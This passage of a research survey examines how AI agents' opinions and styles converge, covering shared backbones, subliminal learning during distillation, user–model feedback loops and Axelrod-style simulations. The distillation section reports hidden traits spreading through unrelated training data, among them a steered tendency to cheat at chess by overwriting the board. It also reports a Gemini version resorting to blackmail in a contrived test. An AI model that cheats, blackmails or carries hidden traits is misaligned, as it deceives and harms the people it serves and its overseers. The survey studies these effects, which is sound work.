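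Agents with more freedom moved further from the original text. Attraction was strongest when they continued a text and weakest when they rephrased it. It was also stronger for toxicity than for the other properties, and toxicity quickly fell to almost zero. The position of an attractor could depend on the model. GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 8B tended to shorten texts, while GPT-4o mini and Mixtral tended to lengthen them. A model's effect over many steps could not always be predicted from a single response. In one comparison, Mistral 7B's text was less toxic than Llama 3 8B's at first, but Llama's was much less toxic after nine steps.

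Texts can end up different even when the attractor is strong. If the final measurements varied widely but were unrelated to the initial ones, s would be 0 and the strength would be 1, the maximum. Strength measures how little the end of a chain depends on its start, so the spread of the final texts has to be checked separately. With the two Llama 3 models, positivity ended up around two common levels instead of one, which a straight line can't describe. The four properties are also poor measures of values, because an argument for a higher retirement age and one against it can be equally long, difficult and positive.

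### Similar answers from different companies' models

Agents with different backbones may still be under similar influences if the backbones favour the same answers. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 100 open-ended requests from real chatbot conversations. In the main comparison, 25 models each answered every request 50 times. The study measured how similar two answers were in content on a scale where unrelated answers score between 0.1 and 0.2.

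When a model answered the same request several times, the average similarity between its answers was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers from different models were nearly as similar, averaging 0.71 to 0.82 depending on the pair. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, from companies in different countries, averaged 0.81 and used some of the same phrases to advertise an iPhone case. When asked for a metaphor about time, models most often compared it to a river.

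Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that the comparison with unrelated answers makes these similarity scores look more impressive than they are. Two answers to the same request share a subject and usually a format, even if their ideas differ. Using answers from the original study, they found that pairs expressing different ideas had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72. The lowest average similarities between models are therefore about what answers with different ideas would produce. But similarities above 0.8 were two to three times as common in the original study as among pairs with different ideas, so the models do seem to repeat ideas.

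The metaphors provide evidence that doesn't depend on this scale. Schaeffer and colleagues collected 750 answers from 15 newer models made by Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and another model identified what each answer compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of them. Among the 617 answers that gave only one metaphor, the share was 85.1%, so two such answers chosen at random would match at least 72% of the time. In Axelrod's model, that would correspond to a q, the number of equally likely traits, below 1.4. But answers about time were among the least varied of the 12 topics they tested, and people often compare time to a river too. Neither study compared the models with people. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers but suspected that language models had written most of those they received.

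Metaphors and advertisements are also poor proxies for values. Ten models made nearly identical choices in situations based on requests for advice, which is more direct evidence that different backbones can have similar values. In both cases, the models answered without different personas.

### A model with individual targets

A model of how people write with AI assistance can show what happens when a shared backbone and individual personas both influence agents. In *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use*, Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen (2026) describe each author's style as a list of probabilities, such as how often the author uses each of several words. After every use of the model, the author's style p_i moves part of the way towards a target a_i:

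p_i(t + 1) = (1 − α_i) × p_i(t) + α_i × a_i.

The number α_i, between 0 and 1, determines how fast author i's style changes. If all authors have the same target, their differences shrink exponentially. If each has their own target, their styles approach those targets and end up as diverse as the targets are.

The target itself can be a mixture of the author's preferred style r_i and the model's style q₀:

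a_i = (1 − λ) × r_i + λ × q₀.

Here λ is the pressure to conform, from 0 for an author who ignores the model's style to 1 for one who adopts it completely. The model's contribution is the same for everyone, so it cancels out when we subtract one author's target from another's. The final difference between two authors' styles is (1 − λ) times the difference between their preferred styles.

Suppose one author prefers to write "moreover" instead of "also" 20% of the time and another prefers to do so 80% of the time, while the model does so 60% of the time. Both authors start at their preferred rates and move halfway towards their targets at each step (α = 0.5).

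| Pressure to conform (λ) | First author's target | Second author's target | Gap after three steps | Final gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 80% | 60 points | 60 points |
| 0.5 | 40% | 70% | 34 points | 30 points |
| 0.9 | 56% | 62% | 13 points | 6 points |
| 1 | 60% | 60% | 7.5 points | 0 |

The last two rows lead to different outcomes but look much alike after three steps. A short experiment may therefore be unable to tell a population that will become uniform from one that will keep a little diversity.

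Thejaswi and colleagues also considered models that learn from their users. If a shared model learns from everyone's writing, its style changes, but the final gap between authors with equal λ is the same as with a model that doesn't learn. If each author has a personal model, and a share ρ of what it learns comes from that author, the final gap is (1 − λ)/(1 − ρλ) times their original gap. With λ = 0.9 and ρ = 0.5, the two authors would end 11 points apart instead of 6. Agents with frozen weights don't learn this way, but notes about an agent's own earlier answers might also help it stay different from others.

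Authors who choose how much to conform may conform more than is best for the group. Thejaswi and colleagues assume that authors gain from writing like the model, lose by departing from their preferred style, and gain from being different from each other. If these three effects have weights of 3, 1 and 1, authors choose λ = 2/3, although λ = 1/2 would be better for the group. They conform too much because each author who conforms also makes the others less distinctive but has no reason to take this into account. Diversity, by the study's squared measure, would be 2.25 times as high at λ = 1/2. These figures assume that authors differ from the model in unrelated ways. AI developers could face a similar problem if each gives its agent standard values for convenience, while all would benefit from agents that judge independently.

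To apply the model to AI agents, we can treat the persona as the preferred style and λ as the influence of the backbone. In *Beyond Alignment*, agents with different nationalities averaged about 65% of the diversity of the human reference. If the backbone pulled all answers towards its own by the same proportion, λ would be about 0.35, or slightly higher after a correction for random variation. This estimate is rough because the backbone may affect some countries and questions more than others.

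The pull also takes effect faster on AI agents than on the human authors. The authors change over repeated uses of the model, but an agent's first answer already comes from its backbone. This fits the finding that much of the intended diversity was missing before agents interacted.

### What can keep agents apart

A persona can preserve differences between agents as long as it stays in the context, the backbone model doesn't override it completely, and it is relevant to the question. Two agents with different nationalities may give the same answer about water limits for farmers if their backbone model doesn't connect either nationality with a position on the subject.

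Users' instructions can work in the same way if different users want different things. An instruction that all agents receive is another shared source, even if it asks for originality. Schaeffer and colleagues told all 15 of their models to answer as a poet known for startling imagery that avoids clichés. By one measure, the variety in the combined answers more than tripled, but the effective number of distinct ideas rose only from 3.34 to 3.99, which could be due to chance. With this instruction, at least a third of the answers became too unusual to classify, so it may have produced new ideas that this count missed.

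Agents can become alike by all rejecting the same source. In *Dyadic and social influence on the Axelrod model with clever Mass Media*, Rodríguez and Moreno gave agents little confidence in a broadcast message. The agents seldom adopted traits that matched the message and readily replaced any they had. In some simulations, almost the whole population settled on a single culture that shared no traits with the message. AI agents that all avoid the most obvious answer could likewise all settle on the second most obvious one.

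Different backbones can add to the differences between personas or cancel them out. With two backbones whose usual styles are q₁ and q₂, the final difference between two authors is

(1 − λ) × (r₁ − r₂) + λ × (q₁ − q₂).

Suppose the two authors from the example have λ = 0.5, and one of them uses a second model that writes "moreover" 30% of the time. If the author who prefers 20% uses it, the two end up 45 points apart instead of 30, but if the author who prefers 80% uses it, they end up only 15 points apart. Mixing backbones at random could therefore add little diversity on average, even if the backbones differ considerably.

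Backbones differ in some properties but not in others. In the retelling experiments, some models made texts longer and others shorter, but toxicity fell to almost zero with all of them. Mixing backbones is therefore least likely to preserve diversity in the values that all companies train into their models, and more likely to preserve it where companies choose different values or don't train for a particular one.

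## Imitation through training and through users' choices

An agent that copies an answer in conversation still has the same underlying model, so it is likely to return to its earlier answer once the conversation is no longer in its context. Imitation can also change the agent's default answer, when developers train models on text that other models wrote or when users replace their assistant's model or instructions with those of another user's better-performing assistant. Both processes are slower than conversation, but their effects last longer.

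### Learning a preference from numbers

Distillation means training one model on another's outputs. If the outputs express opinions, the new model can learn them as it would from any other text. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that a preference can also spread through text unrelated to that preference, an effect they called subliminal learning. The work has appeared in *Nature*, according to Scientific American.

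Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5-7B, a model with freely available weights:

1. Tell the model that it loves cats, and ask it to continue short lists of numbers. This copy is the teacher.
2. Discard every answer that contains anything except numbers in the requested format.
3. Train a fresh copy of the same model, the student, on the remaining lists, without the instruction about cats.
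4. Ask the student for its favourite animal in 50 different wordings.

After training on 25,800 lists, students answered "cat" 87% of the time when trained with low-rank adaptation (LoRA) and 3% of the time when trained with full fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning can change every weight in the model, whereas LoRA leaves the original weights alone and adds a simple correction to each table of weights. For a table of 1,000 by 1,000, full fine-tuning can adjust a million numbers independently, while the simplest LoRA correction, of rank 1, has only 2,000 adjustable numbers.

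Results like these had led Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, to doubt that the effect was general. In their tests, it was strongest at intermediate ranks and disappeared with full fine-tuning. Feng and colleagues attribute the peak at intermediate ranks to using the same learning rate (which sets the size of each training step) for every rank. When they tuned the learning rate for each rank separately, the lowest ranks transferred the preference best. Full fine-tuning also transferred it strongly with 500,000 lists, but repeating 10,000 lists up to 40 times did not make up for having fewer lists.

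Subliminal learning is slower than conversation, where a single message can change an agent's answer. Demonstrations of subliminal learning usually need tens of thousands of training examples, according to *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026).

The new preference may also appear only in some contexts. Nief and colleagues trained a student on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher, with a standing instruction that called the student ChatGPT. After training, the student mentioned wolves in 97.9% of its answers when given the same instruction, but in only 0.9% when the instruction called it Qwen. Agents that share a retrained backbone but have different instructions may therefore differ greatly in how much they express a preference the backbone has learned.

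### Why the starting model matters

Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, recount that in the original experiments a preference for owls passed between models trained from the same starting model, but not from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, offer an explanation based on activations, the numbers a model calculates internally as it processes text. Researchers can push a model towards a trait by adding a fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, to its activations.

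Blank and colleagues found the vector for a love of cats by giving the model the same requests with and without the instruction about cats and averaging the difference in its activations. Training on the teacher's numbers shifted the student's activations in a similar direction. When the researchers removed the vector from the teacher while it was writing, the student acquired almost none of the preference. Undoing the corresponding shift in a trained student removed more than half of the effect.

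The vector also slightly changes which numbers the teacher writes, in a way that depends on the teacher's weights. A student with the same weights can imitate the numbers by learning the vector, and so also acquires the love of cats. In a different model, a love of cats may affect numbers differently. Blank and colleagues tested this by adding vectors for ten traits to Qwen and OLMo. The vectors helped each model predict the numbers it had written when given the trait, but OLMo's vectors made it worse at predicting Qwen's numbers.

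This kind of influence is weaker when the teacher and student have different starting models, but Feng and colleagues still found weak transfer. They also describe phantom transfer, in which a teacher that prefers, say, the United Kingdom answers ordinary questions, and researchers remove every answer that refers to the country. A student trained on the remaining answers can still acquire the preference, even if it has a different starting model, probably because those answers contain subtle hints that people and language models can often detect.

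A model can pass on a preference even if it writes none of the training text. In logit-linear selection, a model scores existing pairs of answers by how much an instruction, such as one to love owls, increases its preference for the better-rated answer. Models trained on the highest-scoring pairs can acquire the love of owls. Developers who use models to select training data may therefore spread those models' preferences too.

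### From favourite animals to behaviour

A favourite animal is a poor proxy for a value. *Subliminal Steering* (Morgulis and Hewitt, 2026) reports that the usual method, which uses an instructed teacher, transferred a simple preference in only one of four models and failed to transfer the more complex statement "AI is superior to humans."

Dubiński and colleagues tested a trait closer to a value, the tendency to cheat. They used a steering vector to make a teacher cheat at chess, for example by overwriting the position on the board. The teacher tried to cheat in every game. Students trained on its number lists tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the untrained model. Students trained on numbers from an unsteered teacher, or from teachers with random steering vectors, tried to cheat in at most 7.3% of games, so training on numbers does not by itself cause cheating.

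These students learned from the teacher's probabilities for its 32 most likely next words or word parts, which contain more information than the finished text. A company that trains on a competitor's published text usually lacks these probabilities. Even with them, the students acquired only about 53% of the difference between the untrained model and the teacher. If each student taught a fresh copy of the original model and passed on the same fraction each time, the next student would try to cheat in about 36% of games. A hidden trait could fade this way over several generations, although nobody has tested this in this setting.

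Teacher models also pass on unintended behaviour in ordinary distillation. *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* examines a version of Google's Gemini trained only on example answers. This version was confused about the date and resorted to blackmail in a highly contrived test, largely because of the model that had written the examples. Replacing the answers to small sets of prompts with another model's answers removed these behaviours, but deleting the prompts did not. In *Open distillation of hereditary traits* (2026), Arthur Conmy describes a simple way to study such inheritance with openly available models, using traits such as Gemma 3's frequent negative emotion.

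### Is a shared starting model like cultural overlap?

Similarity makes influence easier in both Axelrod's model and subliminal learning, but Axelrod's agents need a trait in common, while the teacher and student in subliminal learning need similar weights. Two copies of a model with opposite personas may therefore be well suited to subliminal learning even if they disagree on every question about values. Models from two companies that agree on 222 of 223 questions may be poorly suited to passing on the last answer through unrelated text.

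Copying in Axelrod's model also makes further copying more likely, because it raises the overlap between the two agents. A student model that learns to love cats already had the same starting model as its teacher, and the new preference does not bring their starting models any closer. Different starting models also don't prevent all copying, as an overlap of 0 does, because any model can learn an opinion that its training text states openly.

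Training also affects many agents at once. If 10,000 agents run on five backbone models, retraining one model changes about 2,000 agents on average. Their personas may preserve some differences among them, but the answers they give without personas all change together. For the purposes of training, the population is therefore five models, and distilling all five from the same teacher could remove much of their variety in a single round.

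### Feedback between models and users

Models also learn from people, who in turn learn from models. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* that this loop can reduce the diversity of opinion and entrench false beliefs. In their mathematical model, N − 1 users and one AI model estimate an unknown quantity. The users keep making new measurements and report their overall estimates to the AI model, which combines them and reports the result back.

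The AI model counts each user's evidence at a fraction λ₁ of its stated weight, and the users count the AI model's evidence at a fraction λ₂. Because users don't realise that its estimate includes their own earlier reports, they count the same evidence twice. Each round trip multiplies the total weight of this recycled evidence by

(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂.

With 100 users and both fractions at 0.2, the result is 4. Recycled evidence then outweighs new measurements, and the group becomes certain of a wrong value. If both fractions are 0.05, the result is 0.25, so recycled evidence fades and everyone approaches the truth. Qiu and colleagues prove that the threshold between these outcomes is 1. A larger group does not necessarily exceed it, because people may give each other's views less weight as the group grows.

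Users end up agreeing both above and below the threshold. The threshold determines whether they agree on the truth, but we can't use it to predict when several opinions will survive. The model is also harder to apply to values, because many questions about values have no agreed correct answer that repeated measurements could reveal.

Qiu and colleagues then simulated the loop with 100 agents that started with different opinions on a topic from the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView. An "authority" read all their opinions and broadcast a summary, and the agents updated their views. On all four topics, opinions converged near one end of the scale. But the agents and the authority all ran on GPT-4.1-Nano, which may have been biased toward that position. The instructions also presented the authority as an expert. A comparison run in which the authority broadcast a fixed statement instead of a summary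 would help show how much of the convergence came from feedback.

The evidence from real users is mixed. The researchers analysed a year of conversations by 167,062 people on a website that gave access to ChatGPT models. They measured diversity by how closely related the moral, political and religious concepts in users' messages were. Diversity fell over time among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 users. The trend in diversity turned downwards when the website switched to a newer version of a model, which happened three times in the data.

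The timing suggests that new versions contributed, but other changes around the same dates could have had the same effect. For the most active 1% of users, all six estimates of the effect on individuals were negative, but only two were statistically significant. The messages also show what people discussed with a chatbot, which may differ from what they believe. Two users with opposite views on abortion may mention much the same concepts. Qiu and colleagues call their evidence preliminary and propose randomised experiments.

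Personal models could limit convergence between users, but Qiu and colleagues warn that each person could then be caught in a separate feedback loop. A population might keep many opinions while each becomes harder to change.

### Copying the most successful users

Agents can become more alike without learning from each other if their users copy each other's choices. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, simulated 512 users who each chose an assistant from six combinations of model (Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite or GPT-5.4 Mini) and attitude (selfish or collective).

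Each model described strategies in words for three games and then turned them into code. The researchers collected 512 strategies for every game and combination, some of which reacted to what others did. The assistants could not communicate and saw only how many players had cooperated in the previous round.

In the public goods game, players choose whether to contribute one unit. The game doubles all contributions and divides the total equally among all players. If everyone in a group of four contributes, each ends up with 2 units per round, and if nobody does, each keeps 1. But a player who free-rides while the other three contribute ends up with 2.5, and the contributors end up with 1.5 each. In the collective risk game, everyone receives a benefit if at least half of the group contributes. In the common pool game, players harvest a resource that regrows unless they take too much.

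The simulation repeats these steps for 2,000 generations:

1. Put users' assistants into random groups of 4 or 64, depending on the experiment, until each has played at least four games of 20 rounds.
2. Convert each user's total payoff to a score between 0, the lowest possible, and 1, the highest.
3. Let each user compare scores with one random other user and perhaps copy that user's model and attitude.
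4. Replace each user's model with a random alternative with probability 0.25%, and do the same for the attitude.
5. Give every user whose combination changed a new strategy written for it.

The probability that user i copies user j follows the Fermi rule:

p = 1/(1 + e^(−β(π_j − π_i))).

Here π_i and π_j are the two users' scores, and β determines how strongly success affects copying. Willis and colleagues set β to 1. If j's score is 0.5 higher, i copies j with probability 1/(1 + e^(−0.5)), or 62%. The probability is 50% if the scores are equal and 38% if j's score is 0.5 lower. Success gives a combination only a moderate advantage in each comparison, but this adds up over many generations. The 0.25% mutation rate causes two or three changes of model or attitude per generation across the population.

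The table shows averages over the last 100 generations of 100 runs. Welfare is 0% at the lowest total payoff the group could have earned and 100% at the highest.

| Game | Group size | Most common combinations | Collective attitude | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 4 | Gemini selfish 27%, Claude selfish 24% | 40% | 65% |
| Public goods | 64 | GPT selfish 65%, Gemini selfish 16% | 11% | 4% |
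| Collective risk | 4 | GPT selfish 38%, Claude selfish 31% | 18% | 57% |
| Collective risk | 64 | GPT selfish 80%, GPT collective 7% | 9% | 23% |
| Common pool | 4 | Gemini collective 43%, Gemini selfish 41% | 56% | 91% |
| Common pool | 64 | Claude selfish 38%, GPT selfish 29% | 19% | 15% |

In groups of 64, the selfish attitude dominated all three games and welfare was low. A free-rider in the public goods game earns one unit more per round than the contributors in the same group, whatever the group's size. Contributors can do better on average only if they often end up in groups with other contributors. If half of all players contribute, the chance that a group consists entirely of contributors is one in 16 for groups of four and about one in 18 billion billion for groups of 64.

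Many runs of the public goods game with groups of four probably kept several combinations, although the averages alone would also fit a different monoculture in each run. If every run had ended with a single combination, the standard error of Gemini selfish's 27% would be about 4.4 percentage points, but the reported figure is 2. Mutation also keeps reintroducing combinations that have disappeared.

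Stronger selection usually reduced variety. When Willis and colleagues raised β to 4, the share of GPT selfish in groups of 64 rose from 65% to 86% in the public goods game and from 80% to 93% in the collective risk game. In the common pool game with groups of four, Gemini selfish rose from 41% to 87%, but welfare also rose slightly, to 94%. Gemini's selfish strategies cooperated well in small groups, so the name of an attitude does not reliably predict how the agent behaves.

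The results are some evidence that group size can change what selection favours, but they don't predict which products people will choose. The simulated users knew each other's payoffs, could switch freely and had no brand loyalty, and all three models were small versions working with low reasoning effort.

### How copying success differs from copying similar agents

Unlike Axelrod's rule, the Fermi rule does not protect differences between agents that have nothing in common. A user can copy someone with a different model and the opposite attitude, even if their assistants have never interacted. Preventing agents from reading each other's messages would therefore not preserve their diversity if their users still compare results.

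Users also copy more at once than agents in Axelrod's model, which adopt one trait at a time. A user who switches to another model gets all of its tendencies, including those that had nothing to do with its success. In the common pool game with groups of four, 84% of users ended up with Gemini, although both attitudes remained common. If the models had differed in their answers about religion or the retirement age, Gemini's answers would have spread too. Success in one task can therefore reduce diversity in unrelated values.

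Selection can preserve differences when being different is an advantage. In the collective risk game with four players, everyone receives 2 if at least two contribute, and anyone who doesn't contribute keeps an extra 1. If exactly one other player contributes, a player earns 2 by contributing and 1 by free-riding. If two others contribute, the player still earns 2 by contributing but 3 by free-riding. A player therefore does better by contributing when the group is one contributor short, but not when it already has enough.

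Which behavior succeeds also depends on the rules. In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2026) simulated groups that share a renewable resource and can punish members who take too much, though punishing also leaves the punisher worse off. Agents that followed simple programmed rules copied successful peers using the same kind of formula as Willis's users. Their cooperation faded after the researchers turned off punishment.

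The language-model agents in Gupta and colleagues' framework read about other agents' results and decide how to respond, rather than automatically copying a peer's strategy. Their underlying language model therefore also affects which successful behaviour spreads.

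## Axelrod's experiment repeated with language-model agents

Two experiments have put language-model agents on Axelrod's grid and let them decide whether to adopt a neighbour's traits. Both come from Renmin University of China and use the same simulator, and the first paper's five authors all worked on the second. These experiments seem to be the only direct repetitions, so nobody has checked the results independently.

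In *YuLan-OneSim*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) used the experiment to test a simulator that turns a description in ordinary language into a working program. In *LLM Agents as Social Scientists*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) added S-Researcher, a system in which language models also design the experiment, analyse the results and write the report. Both experiments placed 100 agents on a 10 by 10 grid and ran for 100 rounds, with five features that each had five possible traits (F = 5 and q = 5). The features in the second experiment were music, diet, fashion, political orientation and leisure activities.

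Both teams conclude that neighbours became more alike while the population stayed diverse, as Axelrod's theory predicts. But with five features and five traits, all of Axelrod's own runs ended in a monoculture.

### What the teams measured

| Experiment | Measure | Early value | Later value |
|---|---|---|---|
| YuLan-OneSim | Average overlap between neighbours | – | Above 0.50 by round 60, still rising |
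| YuLan-OneSim | Number of regions divided by number of agents | – | 0.35–0.40 |
| S-Researcher | Average similarity | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| S-Researcher | Cultural diversity | 1.0 | 0.65 |
| S-Researcher | Neighbouring pairs with an overlap of at least 0.6 | 12% | 50% |
| S-Researcher | Agents in clusters of four or more | 0% | 38% |
| S-Researcher | Share of the most common trait on each feature | 20% | 32–37% |

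The S-Researcher figures come from three runs, and the later values are from round 100. Wang, Li and colleagues take a diversity of 0.65 to mean about 65 distinct cultural "islands".

In the description of YuLan-OneSim, the number of regions fell in the early rounds according to the text but rose according to a figure caption. If the agents started with random cultures, the text must be right. Two neighbours would have only a one in 3,125 chance of being identical, so there would be almost 100 regions at the start and the number could hardly rise.

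The average similarity of 0.24 in S-Researcher fits an average over all pairs of agents but can't be an average over neighbours, although Wang, Li and colleagues present it as a sign of local convergence. If half of all neighbouring pairs have an overlap of at least 0.6, the average for neighbours is at least 0.30. If 35% of agents have the most common trait on a feature and the rest are spread evenly over the other four traits, two random agents match on that feature about 23% of the time.

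Two of the early values differ from what a random start would produce. About 6% of neighbouring pairs should have an overlap of at least 0.6, but the reported share is 12%. The first measurement may have followed the first round of contact, since one event per agent under Axelrod's rule would raise the share to about 10%. The most common of five traits should also start with a share of about 25% among 100 agents, because chance makes some traits more common than others. The increase to 32–37% is therefore smaller than it looks, unless the program assigned traits in equal numbers.

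### Had the agents stopped changing?

*Bridging Computational Social Science and Deep Learning* (2025) formally defines local convergence in Axelrod's model as the overlap between any two neighbours eventually approaching either 0 or 1. An average overlap of 0.5 doesn't show whether this has happened, because half the pairs could be identical and the other half have nothing in common, or every pair could overlap partially.

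The S-Researcher population did not meet this definition at round 100. A 10 by 10 grid has 180 neighbouring pairs. If it contains 65 islands, at most 60 of these pairs can be identical, which happens when one island is a square of 36 agents and every other island is a single agent. But 90 pairs had an overlap of at least 0.6, so at least 30 pairs were similar without being identical and could still have influenced each other under Axelrod's rule.

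In YuLan-OneSim, the average overlap between neighbours was still rising and regions were still merging and splitting, so its population had not settled either. Regions can split through copying alone, without random changes. For example, if an agent with the culture 11111 copies one differing trait from a neighbour with 11122, it becomes a new region.

### Comparison with Axelrod's results

When Axtell and colleagues repeated Axelrod's runs at these settings with their own program, the runs ended with an average of 1.2 regions (standard deviation 0.4), which means that eight runs ended with one region and the other two ended with two regions. A finished run with 35 or 65 regions would therefore contradict Axelrod's result.

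The number of regions before a run ends is a poor guide to the final number. *The Complexity of Cooperation* follows one run with F = 5 and q = 10. After 20,000 events, some regions had grown to four or five agents. After 40,000 there were still dozens of regions, after 80,000 there were four, and by 81,000 the run had ended with three.

Other researchers have seen the same with Axelrod's original rule. *Small world is not enough* (2020) stopped its simulations after a fixed number of steps because the model can converge very slowly. It used F = 5 and q = 3, so only 13% of random pairs of agents had nothing in common. Even so, some simulations had many small cultures and no large one when they stopped.

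Axelrod found that the number of zones (areas through which influence can still pass) predicts the outcome much earlier. In the run with q = 10, the final three zones already existed when there were still dozens of regions. With F = q = 5, two-thirds of neighbouring pairs start with something in common, so nearly the whole grid probably forms a single zone from the beginning. Neither team reports the number of zones.

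Local similarity combined with overall diversity doesn't distinguish Axelrod's model from simpler ones. The voter model has no similarity rule, but it also creates patches of similar agents long before the whole population agrees.

### How long a run needs to be

*Model 10* reports the average time its version of Axelrod's model, run on a grid of 100 agents, took to settle. Each average covers ten runs with the same number of features. The table shows these times converted to events per agent.

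| Simulation | Features and traits | Events per agent until settled |
|---|---|---|
| Axelrod's detailed run | F = 5, q = 10 | 810 |
| *Model 10* | F = 5, q = 10 | 705 |
| *Model 10* | F = 10, q = 10 | 1,087 |
| *Model 10* | F = 15, q = 10 | 1,231 |

None of these has q = 5, but we can estimate how much copying a monoculture requires. A population of 100 agents has 4,950 pairs, and each pair can match on five features, for a total of 24,750 possible matches.

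Suppose n_a agents have trait a, n_b agents have trait b, and an agent with trait a copies b from a neighbour. It loses its matches with the n_a − 1 other agents that have a and gains matches with the n_b agents that have b, so the total number of matches changes by n_b − n_a + 1. If the neighbour had copied a instead, the total would have changed by n_a − n_b + 1. If the two directions of copying are equally likely, each copy adds one match on average.

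Random cultures start with about 20% of the possible matches, so reaching a monoculture takes roughly 19,800 more matches and therefore about 19,800 copies. Each event produces at most one copy, so even if every contact led to copying, each agent would need about 200 events on average.

The language-model agents probably had too few contacts to reach a monoculture. With one contact per round, each agent would have had 100. In a separate test of YuLan-OneSim with about 100,000 agents, the simulator processed 2.9 events per agent per round, which would give 290 events per agent over 100 rounds. The simulator counts every action as an event, so a single contact may involve several events. Even 290 contacts would be well short of the several hundred in the table.

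### Early stopping, reluctance and noise

The same calculation roughly estimates how much the S-Researcher agents copied. Their average similarity rose by 0.04, or about 1,000 additional matches. If the agents changed only by copying and favoured no trait, they made about 1,000 copies, or ten each. That is about 5% of the copying needed for a monoculture, so early stopping alone could explain why so many cultures remained.

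The models may also have copied less readily than Axelrod's rule requires. With one contact per round and an average overlap of at least 0.2, each agent would have copied around 20 times under the rule, instead of ten. But the agents may have had fewer contacts. A lower rate of copying per contact would be unsurprising, since language models differ widely in how easily they adopt other agents' answers. It would slow convergence but not prevent it, as long as the agents kept copying and nothing restored their earlier traits.

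Random changes could keep a population diverse for much longer. At an average similarity of 0.24, an agent that switches to a different trait at random loses about five matches on average, because its old trait is probably common. Copying adds one match at a time, so similarity would level off at 0.24 if one change in six were random. Each agent would then have made at least two random changes in 100 rounds. This is far above the rate of about one in 460 turns at which Klemm and colleagues estimate that noise starts to break up a population of 100.

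In YuLan-OneSim, neighbours were still becoming more alike, so noise had not yet stopped convergence. The number of regions levelled off, but this is weak evidence for noise, since Castellano and colleagues found that Axelrod's model can also seem almost settled long before it is.

Longer runs would help separate the explanations. The number of regions should keep falling if the experiments stopped too early, but stay roughly constant if noise is frequent. The simulator's records could also show how often an agent adopted a trait that the neighbour it had just met did not have, since copying can't produce such a change.

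Longer runs also seem feasible. In the test with 100,000 agents, the simulator ran Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on eight graphics processors and handled about 49 events per second. At that speed, 2,000 rounds with 100 agents would take a little over three hours. A small population may use the hardware less efficiently, but even at a tenth of the speed the run would take less than a day and a half.

### What the design decided in advance

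Wang, Li and colleagues write that the dynamics emerged from the language models' reasoning instead of fixed rules. But they stated in their research question that people interact more with culturally similar neighbours, and their simulation made such neighbours more likely to interact. The scenario in YuLan-OneSim also made contact more likely between similar agents. The experiments therefore can't show that language models avoid agents unlike themselves. To test that, researchers would need a comparison in which similarity doesn't affect who meets whom.

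S-Researcher's own report attributes the result to interaction stopping once two groups become too different. The published measures show how similar the agents were but not how often they interacted, so they don't confirm this explanation.

The models may also have learned in training what result to expect. Wang, Li and colleagues gave the agents no social theory, but S-Researcher's report named Axelrod's. Given only a research question and a short description of the scenario, the system also chose a 10 by 10 grid and five features, as in Axelrod's standard example. This suggests the model designing the experiment drew on Axelrod's work. An individual agent deciding whether to change its taste in music is less likely to have recognised the experiment, but the researchers could check by asking agents what they think it is about.

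Errors in the programs may also have affected the results, because language models wrote the code. Experts rated the simulator's code 4.2 out of 5 on average across 50 scenarios, where 4 means it needs minor corrections. Most errors were logical, such as failing to set a variable's initial value. Even small details of a program, such as the order in which agents take turns, can change how many regions survive.

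### Testing the model's predictions

Axtell and colleagues distinguish two standards for deciding whether one simulation reproduces another. Distributional equivalence requires the two to produce statistically indistinguishable results. Relational equivalence, which is easier to meet, requires them to show the same relationships, such as more traits leading to more regions.

The language-model experiments do not meet the first standard because their populations had not settled, or the second because neither team varied F or q. To test whether more traits preserve variety and more features reduce it, as Axelrod found, researchers could raise q from 5 to 15 and then raise F to 15 as well. They should continue each run until the agents stop changing or the number of regions has stayed steady for a long time.

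Such a test would also need more runs. Wang, Gao and colleagues present a single simulation, and Wang, Li and colleagues ran theirs three times. Axelrod ran each combination ten times and still got widely varying results when several cultures survived. The two language-model experiments ended with quite different numbers of regions, although they used the same F, q and grid. The difference could be due to chance, the underlying model, the generated code or the number of contacts per round.

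Wang, Li and colleagues acknowledge some of these limits. Experts who reviewed S-Researcher's reports often criticised the lack of robustness checks, and the team recommends repeating experiments with different underlying language models. The team also found that language-model agents' responses varied 20 to 300 times less than people's, and advises researchers to include human participants when differences between individuals matter. This advice applies to a study of why cultural differences persist among people. When the aim is to predict how AI agents will behave, low variability is a property to measure rather than a flaw in the simulation, but it may differ between models and tasks.
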